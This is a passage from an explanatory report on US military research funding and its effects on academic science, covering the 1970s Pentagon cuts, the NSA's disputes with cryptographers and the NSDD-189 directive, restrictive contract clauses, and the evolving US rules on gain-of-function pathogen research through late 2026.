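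Scientists faced other problems at the same time. A history published by Optica, the optics society, describes trouble from the mid-1960s, when budget officials worried about paying for both basic research and the Vietnam War. Pentagon auditors had also found the military's returns on basic research disappointing. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) puts more weight on the Nixon administration's deep cuts to federal science funding, which began a 15-year slump in physics. The historian Alma Steingart told Columbia Magazine that the economy had worsened and that people felt universities were producing too many PhDs.

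These other causes make it harder to use the 1970s as a natural experiment, in which an event outside scientists' control takes money from some of them but not from similar scientists. Physicists who left universities after 1970 may have done so because they lost a Pentagon grant or because there were few jobs in physics.

### What happened to the scientists

Gross and his co-authors deal with part of this problem by comparing scientists who were early in their careers in 1970 and had Pentagon funding with their peers. Those with Pentagon money were more likely to leave universities, and many of them went to industry. A weak economy or a general surplus of PhDs would have hurt the peers as well, so it doesn't readily explain the difference. It is harder to rule out problems that were worst in the fields the Pentagon favoured, such as the slump in physics.

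The cuts also harmed the wider research system. Gross and colleagues find that the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs fell afterwards, as did research output. Some scientists who had lost Pentagon money became more likely to patent, but science-based innovation seems to have declined overall in the technologies related to their work. The United States also lost some of its lead in fields that the Pentagon had driven.

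The military also lost out. Fewer people with PhDs went to work in the defence industry. In the technology areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science first increased, then declined for a long time. One would expect this pattern if scientists took their existing knowledge to companies, which used it for some years, while universities trained fewer people and did less new research to replace it. If so, a government that tracked only the number of patents would not at first see the harm from cutting basic research.

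### Who filled the gap

The Nixon administration planned to replace some of the lost money. GAO noted that the National Science Foundation's budget request for 1971 included an increase to help it take on good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had dropped. The switch was easy for a few researchers. The Air Force, for example, cancelled a rabies vaccine project partly because the National Institutes of Health already funded such research, and the institutes were already supporting the same investigator.

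Other groups had a harder time. Bardeen's biography describes a shortage of money for university posts and a scramble for funding from the National Science Foundation and the Atomic Energy Commission, which could not immediately replace the lost contracts. The military withdrew, as Mansfield wanted, and civilian funding was meant to follow. The economists report falls in the numbers of scientists and doctorates and in research output, which suggests that civilian agencies never made up the whole loss.

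The Pentagon later tried to rebuild its relationship with universities, in an effort led by George Gamota, a Pentagon research director. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, written by critics of military research, describes how falling federal support left scientists looking for money while Pentagon officials worried about losing control of long-term research. By this account, the shortage of civilian money made military money more attractive.

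### When public money disappears

A study of more recent cuts gives clearer estimates of the effects of losing government funding. Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified narrow fields in which total federal funding had suddenly and temporarily fallen by at least 40%. They compared researchers in those fields with researchers in fields without such a cut, before and after it happened, while allowing for changes that affected a whole university department in a given year.

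After a cut, a researcher's publications fell by about 15%. The missing papers were mostly the more basic and more frequently cited ones. Researchers became roughly twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but the extra patents tended to be cited less. The chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level, and this effect was strongest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

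Companies replaced part of the lost money. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, less than their federal funding did, while private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any. Babina and colleagues think the change of sponsor explains much of the result, because less money alone would not lead people to patent more. Companies usually claim rights over what they pay for, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results. When a private firm owned a patent, that firm had funded the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

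As in the 1970s, researchers published less and some of them patented more. But these cuts were temporary and came from all kinds of federal agency. The publications also come from PubMed, a mainly biomedical database, and the Pentagon is a minor funder of the life sciences. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how much an aerospace engineer would lose if the Pentagon withdrew. But they are a reason for campaigners against military grants to ask who would pay instead. An engineer who loses an open Pentagon grant and takes a company contract may have less freedom to publish.

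### Does money move scientists to new topics?

All this is good evidence that funding increases the amount of research, but weaker evidence that it changes what scientists choose to study. A field that loses its funding can shrink even if the scientists who remain keep the same interests.

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, tested the effect on topics more directly. They matched scientists who had won clean energy grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who had not. They then compared the text of the scientists' publications with the topic of the grant to measure whether the winners' research moved towards what the funder had asked for.

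The research did shift, relative to that of the matched scientists. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that Congress modelled on the Pentagon's ARPA and that tries to attract newcomers to clean energy. Broad calls from the National Science Foundation had less effect. So the wording of a solicitation matters as well as the money. A Pentagon call for work on a defined problem probably redirects researchers more than a general programme that lets them propose their own.

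Matching researchers on their past papers can miss what they already planned to do next. A chemist who applies for a battery grant, for example, may already have decided to work on batteries. The grant would then help her carry out her plan rather than change it. Babina and her co-authors also cite two health-science studies, one by Myers and the other by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, which found that researchers' direction responds relatively little to funding and market opportunities. Scientists have spent years acquiring their skills and equipment, so a funder must plausibly offer a lot to change their direction substantially.

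A funder can also change how academics write. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found in *Science under Threat?* that after the US government's list of undesirable words came out in early 2025, use of those words in sensitive contexts fell sharply among economists at universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation, most of all in writing about gender, race and the environment. Some of these economists may have changed their subject and others only their vocabulary, and the same uncertainty applies to the relevance statements of 1970.

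The evidence supports a moderate version of the critics' claim that military funding influences what scientists study. Targeted money attracts some scientists to a topic, and a large programme that lasts for decades can build up a whole field. But little of the evidence suggests that a single grant turns a person with other interests into a weapons researcher.

### Civilian benefits

Defenders of military funding can point to large benefits outside the armed forces. During the Second World War the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced the resulting inventions and found that the contracts had helped to create clusters of technology companies around the country, which brought more high-tech businesses and jobs. These effects were still growing in 1970.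 An earlier version of the paper also reports large effects on the direction of American invention, which supports the critics of military funding.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) used data on industries in developed countries and on individual French companies to test whether government research money replaces private spending or encourages more of it. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists concentrated on changes in defence research budgets, which depend heavily on wars and politics. They found that when government-funded research increased by 10%, companies increased the research they paid for themselves by around 5% as a result, and that the extra research raised productivity. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

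This is strong evidence that defence research can help the civilian economy. It is less useful for judging university grants, because most of the money in the study went to industry and much of it paid for development. It also doesn't show that military funding is the best way to get those benefits. A government seeking higher productivity could give the same sum to a civilian agency, and the scientists might produce as much or more. The defence budget's advantage may be political, since legislators will often vote for research on security grounds when they would not fund it for its own sake.

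How research topics are chosen also affects the benefits. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2025) compares small companies that narrowly won Air Force research competitions with those that narrowly lost. In open competitions, where companies proposed their own ideas, winning led to more patents, more venture capital and more later military contracts. Winning a conventional competition, where the Air Force specified what it wanted, had little effect on these outcomes. The study covered companies, not universities, but the result counts against the idea that the military must closely direct research to get something useful.

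### When is the direction harmful?

None of these estimates can settle whether military money sends research in a harmful direction. In *Weapons Research Extracts A Toll On Academic Science*, the scientist Carl Leopold objects that "with dollars comes clout", and that an institution whose top priority is developing arms gains influence over what universities study. The evidence on targeted grants makes his claim about influence believable. To conclude that this influence is harmful, one also has to believe either that the weapons are bad or that scientists would otherwise be doing something better.

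After the cuts of the 1970s, fewer PhDs went to work in the defence industry. A Pentagon official would count that as damage, while many of the students who occupied Stanford's electronics laboratory would have counted it as success. Better data on where the PhDs went would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about weapons.

There is little evidence from the 1970s that scientists would work on something better without military money. When the Pentagon withdrew its funding, university research shrank instead of simply turning to neglected civilian problems. A critic can fairly reply that Congress never properly funded the civilian half of Mansfield's plan.

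## Cryptography and the right to publish unclassified research

While the Pentagon was withdrawing money from universities in the 1970s, academics were making important discoveries in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones, had done most of this work in the United States. The academics wanted to publish their unclassified research, but the NSA worried that foreign governments would learn from it. In 1985, after several years of argument about this and other fields, the US government adopted a general rule that officials should classify research if it was too sensitive to publish, and otherwise should not restrict the results.

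### The RSA cipher and who paid for it

With a traditional cipher, two people must agree on a secret key before they can exchange messages safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way to avoid this. Each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, as the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* explains. Cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found the technique, which they called "non-secret encryption", but had kept it secret.

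In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, now called RSA after their initials. A user picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with another number, e. To send the user a message, someone writes it as a number m smaller than n, raises m to the power e, and sends the remainder after dividing by n. The user recovers m by raising that remainder to a private power d and taking the remainder after dividing by n again. This works if e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

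For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, then n is 33, and the user can choose e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, which is the original message. An eavesdropper who could split n into its two primes could work out d. Splitting n is easy when it is 33 but extremely hard when the primes are very large.

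In their 1978 paper, the three inventors acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. So one part of the Pentagon had helped pay for a kind of research that another part soon wanted to stop from being published. The military therefore had no single view of what academics should publish, though the acknowledgement doesn't show that the Navy had asked for a new cipher.

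### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

The first clash came over a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), where academics planned to present several papers on cryptography. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an IEEE member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 required a licence to export munitions, including cryptography with defence uses, and foreigners would be able to hear or read the papers. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA.

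The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also calls the warning unofficial. The warning still led professors to present some of their graduate students' papers for them, so that the universities' lawyers would defend whoever was speaking.

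The next intervention was an official order from the Patent Office. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the office ordered Davida to keep the principles of the device secret from everyone except federal agents, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons, set no end date and didn't say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

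The Patent Office issued these orders under a 1951 law that applies regardless of who paid for the invention. Avoiding military money therefore doesn't guarantee freedom from military control over publication. The inventors of RSA had Navy support and published, while the Seattle engineers, who were developing a commercial product, had to keep quiet about it for months.

### The NSA and the National Science Foundation's grants

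In 1975 a scientist with a National Science Foundation grant asked whether the NSA had the sole legal right to fund research on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for such a right. Two NSA representatives visited the foundation in May 1977, and an official there agreed to send cryptography proposals to the agency for comment. The foundation kept the right to decide for itself and said it would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

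In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that Adleman and Rivest contact the agency about funding instead. If the NSA had funded them, it could have made secrecy a condition of the money.

The foundation itself funded Adleman in December 1980, but on the new condition that he tell it about any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording when Rivest's grant came up. It thought the clause unnecessary because its cryptographers already sent their results to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues for comment. After the two sides agreed on different wording, Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

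In this case a civilian agency added a form of prepublication review to its own grant because the NSA had complained, although critics of military funding often assume that a civilian grant leaves a scientist free to publish. The condition was also hard to follow, because an academic without a security clearance had to judge whether a result might need classifying without knowing which secrets it might reveal.

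### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group first considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA before publication. It rejected this idea partly because its members had not seen classified evidence and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary.

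In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the outcome.

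Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this scheme. It found a security problem in two, and according to Wallerstein everyone involved was satisfied with how those were resolved. This suggests that the agency used the scheme with restraint, but it doesn't show how well the scheme would have handled a really dangerous paper, because an author who expected trouble could choose not to submit one. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that reviewing papers while journals were already considering them might be too late.

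Wallerstein also points out that cryptography was unusually easy to review. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography every day and had the expertise to assess the papers. A Pentagon office reviewing materials science would have had far more papers to read and been much less able to tell which ones mattered.

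### The case for review and the case for openness

The best argument for checking papers before publication is that nobody can take back a published result. A foreign government could use it to adopt ciphers that the NSA couldn't break, to discover that its existing ciphers were weak, or to attack American ones. Outsiders can't easily estimate these risks, because they don't know which ciphers each country uses or which the NSA can already break.

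Cipher equipment also stays in service for a long time. In 1982 the United States was still using some machines designed soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030. A paper that made such machines unsafe could harm the country far more than a 60-day delay would harm the author. This argument holds even if dangerous papers are rare, as long as review is quick and the reviewers are usually right.

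Supporters of openness reply that secrecy also holds back defence. Businesses were coming to depend on computers and electronic messages, which criminals or foreign agents could tamper with. Wallerstein accepts that better encryption would help protect them, and that too much secrecy could therefore damage national security. GCHQ's experience supports this. Its cryptographers found public-key encryption first, but no bank could use it while they kept it secret. Billions of secure internet transactions now rely on the version that academics published. The academics took only a few years to find it independently, so secrecy would not have worked for long.

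Publication also lets other cryptographers look for flaws in a cipher before people trust it. A reviewer working in secret may miss a weakness that hundreds of readers would find.

The BBC's *Geeks v government* suggests that silencing the academics might have prevented the internet as we know it. That is hard to establish, but it would have been a very great loss. Corrigan-Gibbs, in *Keeping Secrets*, thinks both sides' worries proved prescient. Anyone can see the commercial benefits of public-key cryptography, while governments keep most of their intelligence losses secret, so a comparison based on public evidence will tend to favour openness.

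The result may not carry over to other fields either. Reviewers of biological papers have more reason for caution, because a population can't change its immune system the way a bank can change its cipher in response to a new attack.

### The Corson report and its narrow exceptions

In 1982 a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered the same problem for science in general. The Reagan administration was worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western technology for its armed forces. In *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report, the panel agreed that this was happening but found that universities and open scientific exchange contributed very little to it. The panel thought the United States would be safer keeping ahead through good research than trying to hide what it knew.

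The panel thought most university research should be free of any restriction, and that the government should classify the small part that clearly needed secrecy. Between these it allowed for a grey area, where officials could limit access to unclassified work if the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves methods of production.
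- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

The last condition excludes a great deal, because restricting an American paper achieves little if a scientist in a country with weaker controls is about to publish the same thing.

In *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, an appendix to the report, Killian (1982) uses the history of military funding to argue for openness. He says that after 1945 the Office of Naval Research and other Pentagon sponsors made universities more productive by avoiding unnecessary secrecy, and that this strengthened national security. Killian, a former president of MIT, gives a somewhat rosy account. He writes that practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses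 after the war, but Stanford's electronics laboratories did secret work until 1969.

### What the 1985 directive says

On 21 September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Officials are supposed to decide before making an award whether the work needs classifying. If it does, the usual secrecy rules apply; otherwise, they may not restrict "the conduct or reporting" of the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), by the Council on Governmental Relations and the Association of American Universities, which both represent research universities, quotes this wording.

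The directive is simpler than the Corson panel's scheme because it has no grey area. An official who worries about a project must either classify it, which takes legal authority and a reason, or let the researchers publish. This protects academics from the kind of vague pressure that Meyer's letter created. But officials have no milder option for a slightly risky result, so they may classify too much or look for other ways to restrict publication.

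The definition of fundamental research is also partly circular, because research counts as fundamental when the researchers are free to publish it. A university that accepts a limit on publication can therefore lose the protection that would have made the limit improper.

### How the rule works in a contract

Pentagon programme managers and the officers who sign grants and contracts decide whether a project counts as fundamental research. According to COGR (2025), the Pentagon released guidance in August 2025 telling them to presume that all 6.1 (basic) research is fundamental, as is 6.2 (applied) research that a university does on campus, unless the work requires controls. They have a decision tool for doubtful cases. When several organisations share an award, the Pentagon advises officials not to apply restrictions meant for one partner to another partner's fundamental research.

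Some publication clauses require only that the sponsor get a copy of the paper, while others give the sponsor time to read it before publication. Most universities accept such a delay. In GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*, 94.4% of 160 institutions said they let sponsors delay a paper to check for proprietary information. Delaying a paper for a month or two gives a sponsor much less power than being able to stop it.

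Universities complain most about clause 252.204-7000 of the Pentagon's contracting rules, known as the 7000 clause. It forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract until a government contracting officer approves, and companies must include it in their subcontracts. A university is exempt if the officer confirms in writing that the work is fundamental research. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, says the university treats a project as restricted if it involves protected defence information and no such confirmation arrives.

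Export controls narrow the rule further. US law treats giving certain technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the same US laboratory. The results of fundamental research are exempt, so a professor can normally discuss them with students from any country. However, the exemption doesn't cover everything researchers use. In 2007 two universities reported agreements that required them to use export-controlled software. Their results were unrestricted, but both had to write plans limiting who could have access, and one had to build special computing facilities.

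Officials can also label material as controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but must be protected under law or government policy. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been able to write new cybersecurity requirements into its contracts. Contractors that handle this information generally have to put at least 110 security controls in place. COGR warns that these rules could make it harder to tell fundamental research from controlled research. A university could face much of the cost and inconvenience of secret work even though nobody has made a case for classifying the research.

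### How often universities meet these clauses

COGR and AAU asked 20 universities to spend about six months recording restrictive clauses in federal awards, and published the results in 2004 as *Restrictions on Research Awards*. They repeated the exercise with the same universities in the second half of 2007.

| Type of clause | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| The 7000 clause | 47 | 44 |
| Other limits on publication | 58 | 47 |
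| Limits on foreign citizens | 29 | 26 |
| Clauses mentioning export controls | no separate count | 26 |
| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

Limits on publication became slightly less common, and the whole increase in restrictions came from newer kinds. The associations admit that universities may also have become better at spotting and reporting such clauses.

In the first survey, 96 of the 138 clauses came from the Pentagon, and 77 of those reached the university through a company. Much of the problem therefore came from companies passing on terms written for their own contracts, rather than from military attempts to suppress papers. In one later case, a university had worked for a year on a subcontract from a company funded by DARPA (formerly ARPA). The company then told the university that DARPA wanted every publication to carry a notice that it might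 contain export-controlled information. The subcontract did not include this requirement, and the university protested.

Universities negotiated most of the clauses. They turned down 15 awards in the first survey and 16 in the second because they couldn't agree on terms. In the first survey they also accepted limits on publication 29 times, usually reluctantly. Some thought the research was worth it, or that the clause was unlikely to hurt students. Three quarters of the cases for which the first survey gives times took more than a month to settle, and the delays could keep universities from hiring students and students from finishing their theses on time.

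The surveys give the number of clauses but not the number of awards without any, so they can't show what share of Pentagon research was restricted. The associations also campaign against such clauses. But the numbers are good evidence that contracting officers and companies often imposed terms that government policy discouraged.

The Pentagon seems to have accepted this. In June 2008 John Young, its head of acquisition, told the services not to restrict fundamental research unless it was classified or a law, regulation or executive order required it. AAU says the survey was part of the reason. In 2010 Ashton Carter, who then held the same job, repeated that classification was the only appropriate control and told managers not to place other restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The 2025 guidance makes much the same point. Senior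 officials have consistently supported the rule, but they probably keep repeating it because the people who write contracts don't always follow it.

### The directive in late 2026

NSDD-189 is still in force. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), which officials use to check proposals for risky foreign ties, uses the directive's definition of fundamental research. In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) described American research as open. It also called for automated security vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

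The newest restrictions mostly concern whom researchers work with. The Pentagon bars collaboration with listed foreign institutions on the fundamental research it funds, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) has proposed its own limits. In *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, McKenzie (2026) reported in December that research organisations feared the NSF limits would discourage useful partnerships, although the foundation had already dropped some of its most controversial ideas.

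Congress has written several of the Pentagon's partner rules into law, so they fall under the directive's exception for statutes. A president could withdraw the directive without Congress's approval because it is not a law.

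## Pathogen research and the rules on what may be funded or published

Biology is a hard case for the principle that classification should be the only control on research results. A scientist in an unclassified laboratory can make a virus more dangerous, using civilian money and for the sake of public health. The work can cause harm if somebody copies it from a journal or the virus escapes. US officials spent two decades building rules for such research, and in July 2026 they replaced most of those rules with a ban on funding some of the research.

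### The poliovirus paper of 2002

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer and two colleagues at Stony Brook University reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample of the virus. DARPA paid for the research as part of its work on defences against biological weapons.

*Science* published the paper in full after ordinary peer review. The work was unclassified, and no government body was responsible for assessing the danger of publishing it. Wimmer presented the result as a warning that eradicating a disease would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, because somebody could make it again. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising the journal for printing what he considered a blueprint for terrorists. Some virologists complained instead that the result surprised nobody in the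 field.

The immediate risk was fairly low because many laboratories already kept poliovirus and vaccines protected most people against it. The greater concern was which virus someone would make next.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, was already studying the problem. Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, chaired it, and its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. It considered both the poliovirus paper and the Australian mousepox experiment, and proposed that experts should review seven kinds of experiment before they began. These were experiments that would:

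- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help somebody turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted universities' biosafety committees, which already checked genetic engineering experiments, to do the first review. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. In 2004 the government adopted one of its proposals by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But for the next eight years, scientists could do any of the seven kinds of experiment with federal money without a special review of how someone might misuse the results.

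### The H5N1 papers and the board's reversal

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people but doesn't spread efficiently between them. By 2011, more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. That year, two teams submitted papers on whether the virus could become better at spreading, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both had money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a civilian agency, and both had produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study human flu because the two species have similar respiratory systems (GAO, *High Risk Research*, 2026).

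In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work, because it thought misuse could cause a catastrophe. The board could only advise, but the journals waited while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. The officials never found a workable one. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full.

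At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend full publication of Fouchier's. After hearing new evidence and a security briefing, members concluded that the papers would not immediately enable somebody to cause harm, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier had also made clear that his altered virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result it did. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted it an export licence.

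### Did the funder matter?

The poliovirus paper was published without official interference, even though the military had funded it through DARPA. The government did ask journals to cut parts of the H5N1 papers, which its own civilian health agency had funded.

The 2002 poliovirus case and the 2011 flu case can't isolate the effect of the funder, because no advisory board existed in 2002 and a flu virus that spreads through the air is a much greater threat than poliovirus in a vaccinated population. The cases are still evidence against treating a civilian sponsor as a safeguard. NIH funded the more dangerous work because it wanted to know whether a pandemic was coming, and DARPA wanted to protect against biological attack. Both agencies had defensive aims, but the work they funded produced knowledge that an attacker might want.

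### The policies of 2012 and 2014

The government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern" on 29 March 2012, while the advisory board was meeting about the H5N1 papers. The policy applied to 15 dangerous agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu. An experiment came under review if it used one of them and officials expected it to have any of seven effects. The list of effects largely followed the Fink report. The government dropped weapons-making as a separate item and added two effects, making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent.

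If a project matched the two lists, officials also had to judge whether somebody could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. If so, the funding agency and the scientists agreed a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover both the experiments and how the scientists reported them. The agency could also have the work classified, withhold the money, or ask the scientists to omit details from their papers.

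A companion policy in 2014 gave universities the first part of this job. It required each university doing such work with federal life sciences money to have an institutional review entity, a committee that decided whether a project was of concern and helped write the plan.

### The pause of 2014 and the framework of 2017

In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax and H5N1. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading, and asked scientists already doing them to stop voluntarily. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Scientists call experiments that give an organism new or stronger traits "gain-of-function" research, although most of it has nothing to do with pandemics. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, later said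 the pause had stopped 21 projects and NIH had allowed ten of them to resume.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a new framework. According to *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office that ran the reviews, the framework covered proposals reasonably expected to create, transfer or use a potential pandemic pathogen that had been made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. It did not list specific agents, and it excluded viruses found in nature, however dangerous. Before NIH could fund a proposal covered by the framework, it had to refer the proposal to a panel from across the department. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether the scientists could deal with an accident.

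The panel reviewed only four projects, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* gives the outcomes. Two were bird flu projects led by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Peer reviewers had approved both in 2013, but the pause interrupted them. The panel found no equally effective and less risky way to answer their questions, and recommended funding them with changes. NIH released the money in 2019. The panel rejected the riskier parts of the other two projects, which NIH had referred in 2019 and 2024. NIH funded the rest of the first and none of the second.

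### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The four referrals could mean that there were very few dangerous proposals, or that NIH referred too few of them. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) reviewed the framework and concluded that the rules could miss some research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It also objected that scientists and universities had no adequate role in identifying such work.

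In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a single policy to replace the rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The policy's first category covered research that combined agents from a much longer list with specified effects. The second covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed approval at department level. Scientists would have to check their own proposals against both categories before anyone else reviewed them.

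The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days. NIH then withdrew its instructions for implementing the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had a year to prepare and had already written procedures for following it, and for a time no other agency told them what to do instead.

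The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy was ready. The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### What the July 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad. An experiment counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The seven outcomes are almost the same as the effects listed in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to any biological agent that can cause harm. They also cover mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses.

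Below the ban is a category called potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may still fund after a review. A proposal passes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work falls into either category.
2. If it might, the scientist and the university's review entity compare the risks and benefits before applying.
3. A university official certifies the application.
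4. If the agency is interested in funding it, the scientist and the university write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become the banned kind.
5. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
6. The agency decides.

The checks continue once work begins. A scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring a project harmless. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money.

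The policy separately bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions "of concern" and requires agencies to assess laboratory oversight in other foreign countries. It doesn't ban purely computational work, such as designing an organism with software, unless one of those foreign parties is involved. A proposal to make the organism, however, falls under the policy.

### Where the policy stood in December 2026

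The policy had replaced the 2024 one, but the system for applying it was unfinished. Agencies were supposed to set up the review body within 90 days, by 18 October, and to give universities guidance within 120 days, by 17 November, but the policy's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities.

By early December, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy. It wrote that a federally funded research centre would administer the review body, to keep it independent, and that more details would follow "at a later date". NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) makes both the guidance and the review body conditions for lifting the suspension. The projects NIH had flagged in 2025 were therefore presumably still waiting.

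NIH is also rewriting its older laboratory safety rules. It published a draft in August and took comments until 19 October, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The draft covers how scientists handle biological hazards, regardless of who might want to misuse the results.

| Rule | What triggers review | Who decides | Stage | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
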